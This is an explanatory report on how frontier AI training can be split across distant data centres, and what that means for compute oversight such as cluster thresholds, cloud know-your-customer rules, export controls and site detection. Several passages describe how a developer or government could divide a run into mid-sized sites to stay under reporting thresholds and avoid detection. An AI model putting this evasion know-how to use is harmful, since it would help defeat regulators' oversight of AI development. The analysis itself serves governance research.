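# Geographically distributed frontier training and the oversight of AI compute

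## What compute oversight counts, and how a split training run complicates it

Compute oversight is the practice of monitoring and limiting the development of advanced AI through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". The European Union attaches legal duties to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and treaty designers have proposed that inspectors verify what large data centres do. Much of this work assumes that a company trains a model at a single, very large site that is easy to find. Companies can now split the training of one model across sites hundreds of kilometres apart, which changes some of what an overseer would count.

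A training run is the whole computation that produces one model. The model begins as billions of adjustable numbers. Chips process a batch of text or other data, work out how each number should shift to improve the model's predictions, apply the shifts and go on to the next batch, often for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, with the stroke, is the rate at which hardware performs them. A simple product links the two:

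total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak is well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The largest runs need tens of thousands of chips working on the same job. A cluster is a set of chips joined by a fast network for this purpose, and a campus is a group of data-centre buildings on one plot of land. Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta has four operating buildings. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, estimates that the campus's computing equipment draws 636 megawatts (MW). This figure, called IT power, excludes cooling and other overheads. QTS built the campus, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models on them, so an overseer may have to ask three companies about a single campus.

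Two campuses joined by optical fibre can count as one cluster or two, depending on the definition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A regulator who takes the word to mean one machine hall will count the same hardware differently.

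### Why regulators reach for the hardware

The paper by Sastry and colleagues is also the standard argument for overseeing AI through its hardware. It lists four properties that make compute suitable for this. Compute is detectable: a system of 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip the field uses as its standard unit) draws more than 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling, and the building that houses it can cost billions of dollars and needs permits. Compute is excludable because the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model. It is quantifiable because chips are countable and come with data sheets. Its supply is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia held over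 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

Overseeing compute is of little use unless compute is related to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues base that link on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance on its training objective improves predictably with more computation. The link is loose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways developers can gain capability without a large run of their own: training a small model on a large one's outputs, fine-tuning an existing model, or using more computation when the model answers. These are real weaknesses of compute oversight, but they don't depend on geography, since a developer with a single campus can exploit all of them.

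Sastry and colleagues also note the geographical weakness, saying in a footnote that if training across many data centres became more viable, it might make training harder to detect. They add that even when a run is not split, locating the data centre does not reveal which models its chips are training, and that most large data centres also do other work.

### Five things to count

Existing rules and current proposals fasten on five different objects.

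- The run. A training threshold is a total of FLOP above which the developer of a model has legal duties. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction he surveyed has an independent technical way of checking the figures that developers report.
- The cluster. A cluster threshold is a hardware capacity, in FLOP/s, above which the owner must report or register the installation.
- The customer. Most developers rent chips from cloud providers, so a know-your-customer (KYC) rule obliges the provider to establish who rents large amounts of computing.
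- The chip's location. Export controls bar certain chips from certain countries, and they work only if somebody can find out where the chips went after the sale.
- The visible site. Buildings, cooling equipment, heat and electricity use give outsiders something to observe without the owner's help.

Splitting a training run affects some of the things that compute oversight counts much more than others. The total FLOP is the same wherever the operations take place, and a smuggled chip is in the wrong country whether it sits with 500 others or 50,000. But each cluster or site gets smaller when the developer divides the hardware among several. The developer still counts as one customer if it rents everything from one provider under one name, but as five if it rents from five providers.

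### Three cases that debate often merges

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction between two terms that many writers use interchangeably. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates one run across several physically distant pools of compute. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central entity coordinates the work. The distinction is worth keeping, though not everyone observes it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single developer running 23 linked sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. This report calls that arrangement multi-campus training.

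For oversight, multi-campus training also needs to be divided by site size. No standard size classes exist, so this reference uses its own working definitions, based on IT power: a large site has 100 MW or more, a mid-sized site has between 5 and 100 MW, and a small site has less than 5 MW. Observers begin to miss sites below the 100 MW threshold. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute finds data centres through news, permits and satellite images, acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. The 5 MW threshold corresponds to roughly 6,000 H100-equivalents on the hardware at Fairwater Atlanta.

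A training run can be split across sites in three ways. One developer can link a few very large campuses by dedicated fibre, as Microsoft is doing with its Fairwater sites. It can instead use many mid-sized sites that it owns or rents, perhaps from several providers under several names. Or many independent parties can pool their hardware over the internet. By 2025, startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters by pooling chips on different continents. Kryś and colleagues report that these models performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size.

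Splitting a training run across a few large campuses takes the same engineering as splitting it across many sites, and the same kind of company is in charge, but the first is much easier for an overseer to detect. A campus of several hundred megawatts is among the easiest industrial sites to find, and linking it to another doesn't hide either one. A developer's success in linking two giant campuses is therefore only weak evidence that anyone can hide a run in twenty modest buildings. With an internet pool, a regulator may find no single company to hold responsible.

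### A running example

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, and in July 2026 it still listed this as the largest known run. Suppose a developer wants to carry out a run of that size in 100 days, with its chips achieving 30% of their peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware needs a combined peak of

5×10^26 ÷ (8.64×10^6 × 0.30) ≈ 1.9×10^20 FLOP/s.

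The number of chips this requires depends on numerical precision. A chip handles numbers stored in 8 bits about twice as fast as numbers stored in 16. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalent by the 8-bit rate, 1.979×10^15 operations per second, because most frontier runs, as far as it knows, use 8-bit arithmetic. A developer that trains in 16 bits needs about twice as much hardware for the same run. The electricity needed can be estimated from Fairwater Atlanta, which by Epoch AI's estimate runs 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 MW, or about 0.83 kilowatts each.

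| | 8-bit training | 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one H100 | 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s | 0.99×10^15 FLOP/s |
| Hardware for the run, in H100-equivalents | about 97,500 | about 195,000 |
| IT power | about 80 MW | about 160 MW |
| IT power at each of ten equal sites | about 8 MW | about 16 MW |

The 8-bit column fits Grok 4 better. Epoch AI puts that run at 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 102,500 chips running for 100 days. It puts electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 129 MW including cooling. The power figure is higher than the table suggests partly because xAI used H100s, which do less arithmetic per watt than the newer chips at Fairwater. Epoch warns that both the FLOP and chip-hour figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. An estimate of 80 MW is accurate enough for little more than an argument about orders of magnitude.

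The example run needs about 100,000 H100-equivalents and 80 MW of IT power, or ten sites of 8 MW each. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40% at the electricity meter. Sites of this size fall near the bottom of the mid-sized band. A run of this size was the largest known a little over a year ago, but by the same arithmetic the whole Fairwater Atlanta campus could finish it alone in about 13 days. A developer willing to wait 200 days would need half as many chips.

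Frontier runs in 2026 may be considerably larger. The "largest known" run is only the largest that outsiders can estimate, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of the example, over the same 100 days, would need about 490,000 H100-equivalents and 400 MW, or ten sites of 40 MW or fifty of 8 MW.

### The worry as an argument

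The case that split training defeats compute oversight has four premises:

1. Oversight relies on one identifiable large cluster.
2. Developers can split frontier training between sites.
3. Developers have reason to split it.
4. The parts are harder to see, or to add up, than the whole.

Ansari writes that most of the monitoring and enforcement mechanisms he reviewed rely on the assumption of centralised, identifiable data centres, and he calls this assumption increasingly fragile. It clearly underlies cluster reporting and the monitoring of electricity use, but it fits export controls poorly. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant because low-communication training (methods in which sites exchange updates rarely or in compressed form) changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. The assumption is therefore too broad as a statement about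 all compute oversight.

The second premise is well supported for a single well-funded developer. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models that OpenAI and Google trained across several data centres, though the companies have not published the distances between them. Epoch AI estimates that a far larger run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre, would take at most 5% longer than on one campus and add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built such a system. In the same article, Epoch AI considers frontier runs unlikely on hardware pooled over the ordinary internet.

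Developers split training runs mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities are wary of building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked enough compute in one location for a much bigger pretraining run. Epoch AI also notes that if developers stop lengthening their runs, they could compensate by distributing training across more clusters.

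But these pressures lead to large sites. Long links add points of failure and require more permits, and Epoch AI expects companies to fill single sites of up to about a gigawatt first. It expects them to prefer a split only beyond 10 gigawatts, with hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts at each location. It sees little advantage in spreading a run over a thousand or more very small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them". Grid limits would not force a developer to divide an 80 MW run among ten sites in 2026. The developer may be using capacity it already has in scattered places, or it may be compute structuring, which means dividing a workload to keep each part below a threshold that the whole would exceed. The third premise is therefore the weakest of the four for an ordinary company, but a government that intends to break a treaty already has a motive to split its run.

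The fourth premise combines two claims, one about detecting sites and one about adding up their compute. On detection, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could probably detect 100,000 H100s in one place (almost exactly the size of the run above), but that the chips might be split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, so monitoring would have to cover much smaller sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and says that low-communication methods make each site's computing and bandwidth use indistinguishable from non-AI work, which no one has demonstrated. Ansari points out that no published study gives the false-positive rate for detecting training by its power use, so it is unclear how reliably outsiders could identify even the 80 MW version.

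The total compute used in a split training run is hard to add up when different companies hold the records. If one developer rents ten sites from five cloud providers, each provider sees an unremarkable customer. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the volume of data each site exchanges and the network addresses it communicates with might reveal the connection, but the providers would have to share that information, and a developer could disguise the pattern by synchronising the sites less often. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that divides the 5.8×10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an openly released language model, into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. This is only arithmetic, and whether 58 jobs could still produce one good model depends on how often they must exchange results and how much data each exchange involves.

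## How one training run is divided between distant sites

How a developer divides the work determines how often distant sites must exchange results and how much data they send each time. The developer can keep the standard training procedure and build links fast enough to support it, or change the procedure so that slower links suffice, which usually makes training less efficient. The choice matters to overseers because fast links, unlike slow ones, are large physical installations.

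### Data parallelism

The usual way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. Each site takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. Its chips compute a gradient from that share: the list of adjustments, one per parameter, that would reduce the model's errors.
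3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average to its copy, so that all copies are identical when the next batch begins.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch. The drawback is the exchange in step 3. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, and no site can begin the next batch until the slowest exchange has finished.

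Epoch AI assumes the sites form a ring, in which each site exchanges data only with its two neighbours. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. The sites pass these pieces round the ring, adding their own values as they go, until every site holds the full sum. Each link then carries about one model's worth of data in each direction, however many sites are in the ring. NVIDIA has released software for training across data centres that also reduces long-distance traffic. The chips inside each site combine their gradients first, and only the combined result crosses the long link.

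Developers also divide the model itself, mostly within a single site. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) and must merge their partial results within every layer. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and northern Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, split this way between those sites, would lose about four seconds to the delay each time a portion of data passed through it and back. The delay per hop between servers in one hall is on the order of a millionth of a second.

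Pipeline parallelism is less demanding. Each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. NVIDIA considers both pipeline and data parallelism suitable for long links. Most developers still keep their pipelines within a site, because every stage has to wait for the one before it and losing a site means losing part of the model. Pipelines across sites make more sense when no participant has enough memory for the whole model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes work by the startup Pluralis Research, which compresses the data passing between stages by up to 100 times. Pipelines across sites also work better for larger models, because widening a model increases its computation faster than it increases the traffic between stages.

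### How long an exchange takes

Whether data parallelism works over a distance comes down to one formula:

synchronisation time = bits exchanged ÷ bandwidth + path delay

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and a developer can increase it by laying more fibre. Path delay is the time a signal takes to cover the distance, about 5 microseconds per kilometre of ordinary fibre, and spending more does little to shorten it.

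The most detailed public application of the formula is Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The institute found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with spare capacity of roughly 300 to 800 MW. It imagined a data centre next to each plant and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connecting them. Together the sites could carry out a run of 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4, in about 100 days. As a stress test, Epoch AI assumed that the whole run is pre-training, the stage that teaches a model to predict text and needs the most communication. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

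| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | about 1.8 million |
| Computing time per batch | 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million | about 4.8 s |
| Data per exchange | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | about 1.15 petabits |
| Transfer time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | about 0.19 s |
| Path delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | about 0.024 s |
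| Synchronisation time | 0.19 s + 0.024 s | about 0.22 s |

The exchange takes a little under 5% as long as the computing, which is the basis for Epoch AI's upper limit on the delay. The delay could be shorter in practice, because the chips could start sending the gradients for the last layers while still computing those for the earlier ones.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI's design provides this bandwidth with about 120 pairs of fibres in parallel. The fibre would cost roughly $290 million for the whole ring, mostly for digging, and optical switches at the 23 sites would add about $120 million. The total of $410 million is about 0.5% of the roughly $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for constructing the data centres, excluding chips.

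The design depends heavily on the batch size. Large batches leave more computing time between exchanges, but beyond the critical batch size, extra data in a batch improves the gradient very little. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer disclosed its training details, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would lengthen the run by about 80% unless it overlapped with computing. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the path delay alone would still add 9%.

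A smaller run needs much less bandwidth. With Epoch AI's proportions between parameters, data and batch size, the run of 5×10^26 FLOP on ten 8 MW sites would train a model of about 7.2 trillion parameters, and each batch would take about 15 seconds. Keeping the exchange to 5% of that time requires about 160 terabits per second between neighbouring sites. Four fibre pairs could carry this, and the standard cable in Epoch AI's costing has 144. A developer might therefore rent a few strands in existing cables and dig very little, although it would still need powerful optical equipment at every site and contracts with the fibre's owners.

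Memory would not stop it either. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the model and the training software's records, or about 115 terabytes in this case. A site with 9,750 H100s has about 780 terabytes of chip memory.

### Exchanging less often

An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for standard data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Low-communication training reduces the first term of the formula by sending fewer bits.

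The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site starts from the same shared model and trains its own copy for a set number of batches, H, without talking to the others. These are the local or "inner" steps. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

outer gradient = average over sites of (shared model at the start − site's copy after H steps)

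An "outer" step uses this average to update the shared model, and every site starts the next round from the new version. The outer step also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that updates from successive rounds have in common. With H set to 500, the sites communicate once for every 500 times they would under data parallelism.

DiLoCo is not guaranteed to produce as good a model as data parallelism, because the copies drift apart during the local steps and averaging them is not equivalent to training them together. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. With eight workers and 500 local steps, the 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better), compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the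 same amount of computing and data. Taking eight times as many updates one after another lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long. Increasing the number of local steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by a modest 2.9%.

These models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers kept most inner-training settings the same for every method, which may have made DiLoCo look better than it is. Still, the experiment showed that a language model can be trained using copies that go hundreds of steps without synchronizing.

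Plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic between sites by a factor of H, the number of local steps in each round, but does not reduce peak traffic. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that each outer exchange sends the same amount of data as one exchange in data parallelism. The link is idle for most of the round, then has to carry the whole model at once while the chips wait.

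*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out the traffic between sites by dividing the model into fragments that the sites synchronise in turn. The sites keep computing while a fragment is in transit, so its update arrives a few steps late. They also compress the outer gradients to 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that together these techniques reduce communication about 100-fold compared with simple data parallelism.

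Hiding the exchange behind computation works best on links that are already fairly good. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), updates should arrive no more than about five steps late, because later ones harm the model. Within that limit, the technique raises the share of time the chips spend computing from 85% to 95% on a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). At 100 megabits per second it makes no difference, and the chips compute only 36% of the time. A company with business-grade connections between its data centres therefore benefits much more than volunteers on home broadband.

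### Exchanging smaller updates

Compression reduces the size of each exchange, and developers can combine it with local steps. Quantisation stores every number with fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection. Both throw information away, so developers often add error feedback, in which each site records what it left out and includes it in a later update.

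Quantisation can reduce traffic only so far before the model gets much worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team trained a model of 2 billion parameters at different levels of compression. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the validation loss (the error on text held back from training) by 0.09%, which is negligible. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%. Other compression schemes may do better, and the team suggests exploring some, but another large cut in traffic will probably need something other than coarser rounding.

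### Letting sites fall out of step

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every site must still finish a round before any can move on, so a slow site delays the rest and a broken one stops the run. The same Google team removed this requirement in Decoupled DiLoCo.

The system has several "learners", each a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model, and a "syncer" that maintains the shared version. The syncer does little arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors. Whenever a fragment of the model is due for an update, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready, computes the outer step and sends the result back. It can proceed once a minimum number of learners are ready, which the team usually set to one, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since their last update. Meanwhile, the learners keep training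 and insert the new fragments as they arrive.

A learner that drops out for a short time can resume with its slightly outdated copy of the model. After a longer absence, it fetches a recent copy from another learner, stores the updates that arrive during the transfer, and then applies them to catch up. A learner that joins halfway through the run does the same.

The team tested this mostly with simulated failures. The simulated system had 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful training. The figure for ordinary data parallelism was 58% if it could drop failed chips and continue, and 27% if it could not. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the public announcement of the method, uses the 27% figure for comparison, which makes the advantage over a well-designed conventional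 system look larger than it is.

At the sizes the team tried, Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as those trained with data parallelism. A 5-billion-parameter model that went through the simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for data parallelism without any failures. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size compared, Decoupled DiLoCo was level on text and about a point lower on images. But the team also notes that in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism even before any fine-tuning. Google's researchers have years of experience with these methods, so other groups may not get the same results on their first attempt.

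Different sites can also use different chips. The team combined two types of Google's TPU chips whose speeds differed by 18% and added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the faster ones were idle part of the time and the system lost 16% of its capacity. When it waited for only one, no learner was idle, but the model became clearly worse. Adding a short wait for slower learners restored the quality without causing idle time.

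A company can therefore use old and new hardware in the same run. A developer trying to hide a run could also use whatever chips it had in scattered places, adding or removing sites as the run went on. The team tested something close to this by letting extra learners join for part of a run, as if spare capacity became available at night. When the number of learners quadrupled for half of the training computation, training took 38% less time and the model was about as good.

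### The cost in computing

Low-communication training saves bandwidth but may need more computing to produce an equally good model. The best evidence comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas (copies of the model that train separately), adjusting the batch size and learning rate for each method. With eight replicas, the loss was higher than with data parallelism, but the gap shrank as the models grew, from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the largest. At 4 and 10 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism and four did slightly worse.

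Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in computing. Epoch AI concludes from these results that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same model. It extrapolates "naively" to a factor of 6 at 10,000 nodes, which follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computing needed by 1.5.

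The factor for eight replicas is uncertain. Charles and colleagues fitted all their results to a formula in which loss changes at fixed rates with model size and replica count. By that formula, eight replicas need about 1.6 times the compute of one. But the 1.1% gap at 2.4 billion parameters corresponds to only about 1.25 times the compute of data parallelism, and the trend suggests an even smaller penalty for larger models. At 10,000 nodes, the formula gives a factor of about 9, which is about one and a half times Epoch AI's figure from the same data.

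Neither number for 10,000 nodes deserves much weight. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, so the extrapolation covers more than three orders of magnitude. They also found that a simple power law was among the worst of the formulas they tried at predicting held-out results, and they left the right formula as an open problem. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was no better with 64 replicas than with 16, even though each replica did a fixed amount of work and the larger run therefore used four times the computing.

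For ten or twenty sites, the penalty is probably tolerable. Under Epoch AI's rule, the ten-site run would need just under 1.6 times as much computation, so it would be larger under any regulation that counts FLOP. The developer would need about 125 MW instead of 80, or would have to run the same hardware for about 157 days. For thousands of small sites, the evidence is consistent with anything from a manageable penalty to a prohibitive one.

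Only methods that let the copies of the model diverge need extra computing. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design synchronises the copies after every batch, so it needs none, however many sites take part.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Pre-training is the hardest part of modern training to distribute, but developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted solutions, known as traces, to each problem. An automatic scorer compares the traces, and a training step makes the model more likely to produce the better ones.

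Generating the traces takes most of the chip time, and the machines that do it don't need to communicate with each other. Each machine needs a copy of the model and a list of problems, and sends back text. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. Only the training step involves gradients, and the developer can keep that step at one site.

The sites that generate traces need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. Sending a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each would take about 13 minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets the sites keep generating traces during the transfer, using a copy that is a few updates old, often between two and five.

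This approach also shifts computing towards the sites that are easiest to separate. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by Prime Intellect over pooled hardware, the machines generating traces used four times as much computing as those doing the training, partly because the system discarded groups of traces that the model could not learn from.

Synthetic data generation, in which one model writes text for training another, is even easier to divide between sites. The developer sends each site a model once and can collect the output at any time. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a real 10-gigawatt run would go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so its example, which assumes only pre-training, overstates the communication such a run would need. How well DiLoCo scales matters less as these activities take up a larger share of a frontier run. A site that only generates traces or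 training text does much the same work as one that serves a model to customers.

### The infrastructure each method needs

The bandwidth needed for the ten-site run varies by a factor of about 40,000 depending on the method. The figures below again assume a model of 7.2 trillion parameters and 15 seconds per batch. The two low-communication cases spread the traffic evenly over time.

| How the sites synchronise | Bandwidth between neighbouring sites |
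|---|---|
| Full gradient after every batch, at 16 bits, with at most 5% delay | about 160,000 Gbit/s |
| One twenty-fourth of the model per batch, at 4 bits, as in Decoupled DiLoCo | about 80 Gbit/s |
| Whole model over every 500 batches, at 4 bits | about 4 Gbit/s |

Nobody has published a test of the low-communication methods on a model close to this size, so the lower two rows show what the traffic would be if the methods still worked at that scale. Google's simulations also found that these methods need less bandwidth. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, the team calculated that keeping the chips computing 95% of the time would require 198 Gbit/s with data parallelism and 0.84 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit compression.

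Synchronising a very large run after every batch requires infrastructure that outsiders can find. To build Epoch AI's ring, a developer would have to dig along thousands of kilometres of highway, get permits from several states, and install about 240 high-capacity switches at each site. Even the ten-site version would need fibre pairs reserved for the developer and the equipment to use their full capacity.

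Low-communication training may not need new long-distance fibre. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which he considers relatively achievable with data centres' existing internet connections. An inspector who searched for new long-distance fibre would find Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network but could miss ten mid-sized sites that used Decoupled DiLoCo.

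## What has been trained across several sites so far

Developers have trained frontier models (those among the largest of their time) across several data centres. They have also trained much smaller models at sites hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. No developer appears to have disclosed a frontier pre-training run that spanned distant regions.

### Training runs that developers have disclosed

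Meta has published the most detail about a large training run in more than one building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a single building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Meta used data parallelism between buildings and kept the most demanding communication within one zone of a building. Only 11.3% of the traffic passed between buildings.

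These buildings were close together. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a summary of Meta's design, describes five buildings with at most 3 km between any two GPUs. Li and colleagues report that about 99% of messages between buildings took no more than 85 microseconds, which also suggests a short distance, since light covers at most 17 km of fibre in that time. An inspector would probably have treated the five buildings as one site.

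Google's record is longer but less detailed. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Kryś and colleagues also count Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* makes a slightly stronger claim, that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. For Gemini 2.5, however, Epoch AI describes data parallelism between "nearby" buildings. Campuses can be neighbours or in different states, so none of this establishes that Google or OpenAI has trained a frontier model over a long distance.

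NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then moved half of the work to northern Virginia, about 1,000 km away. NVIDIA reports that the GPUs achieved 51% of their peak rate at one site and 49% across two, so the split setup kept over 96% of the original speed. This is good evidence that standard data parallelism can work over such a distance, but weaker evidence about frontier runs, which use at least thirty times as many chips. Unless the developer also enlarged the batches, each one would take about a thirtieth of the time, leaving the sites much less time to exchange data while the chips compute. NVIDIA doesn't give the bandwidth of the link or the length of the test.

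Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions is the best evidence for training over modest links. Douillard says it was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. But the model was small. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would take about 190 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. A frontier model would need many servers at every site just to hold one copy.

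The remaining disclosed runs used pooled hardware. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. A common approximation gives its compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6×10^22

According to Epoch AI, the contributors' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took up roughly 16% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model that used a similar amount of compute. This is compatible with Kryś and colleagues' finding that pooled runs produced worse models than conventional runs of similar size, because INTELLECT-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

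Larger pooled runs followed. Nous Research trained Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters, and in December 2025 the startup Covenant AI was training Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion. By the same approximation, training Covenant-72B would take about 4.3×10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens.

| Run | Sites | Distance | Link | Compute or hardware | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | five buildings | up to 3 km | local fibre | over 100,000 GPUs | Li and colleagues; ZenML |
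| First Gemini, Gemini 1.5 | several data centres | not public | not public | not public | Transformer; Kryś and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | several buildings | "nearby" | not public | not public | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | several data centres | not public | not public | not public | Kryś and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4 test | two | about 1,000 km | 21 ms round trip | 3,072 GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter model | four US regions | not public | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | not public | Douillard |
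| INTELLECT-1 | pooled hardware | several continents | internet | 6×10^22 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Consilience 40B | pooled hardware | not public | internet | up to about 6×10^23 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B (unfinished in December 2025) | pooled hardware | not public | internet | about 4.3×10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens | Epoch AI |

### Networks announced for larger runs

Microsoft, Google and Meta have all announced networks that could support much larger distributed runs, but this capacity is not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model on them.

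Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents them as parts of one system that can finish training jobs in weeks when they used to take months. Dedicated fibre connects the sites, some of it new and some bought years ago. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for this network. If the figure counts every strand separately, it would equal about 420 miles of a cable with 144 fibre pairs, less than the distance between the sites.

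Microsoft doesn't name a model that it or OpenAI has trained across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says that each Fairwater site runs its own cluster and that the network lets customers divide pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the sites. A customer could therefore use both sites for one model while doing all the pre-training at one of them. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale. This suggests that such runs had not yet taken place when Atlanta opened in October 2025.

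Google's newer network, Virgo, can connect 134,000 TPU chips in one fabric. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) says that an older network, Jupiter, connects the sites, though Virgo is sometimes described as Google's network for training in several regions. Google Cloud claims, again describing what customers could do, that the combined system can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster.

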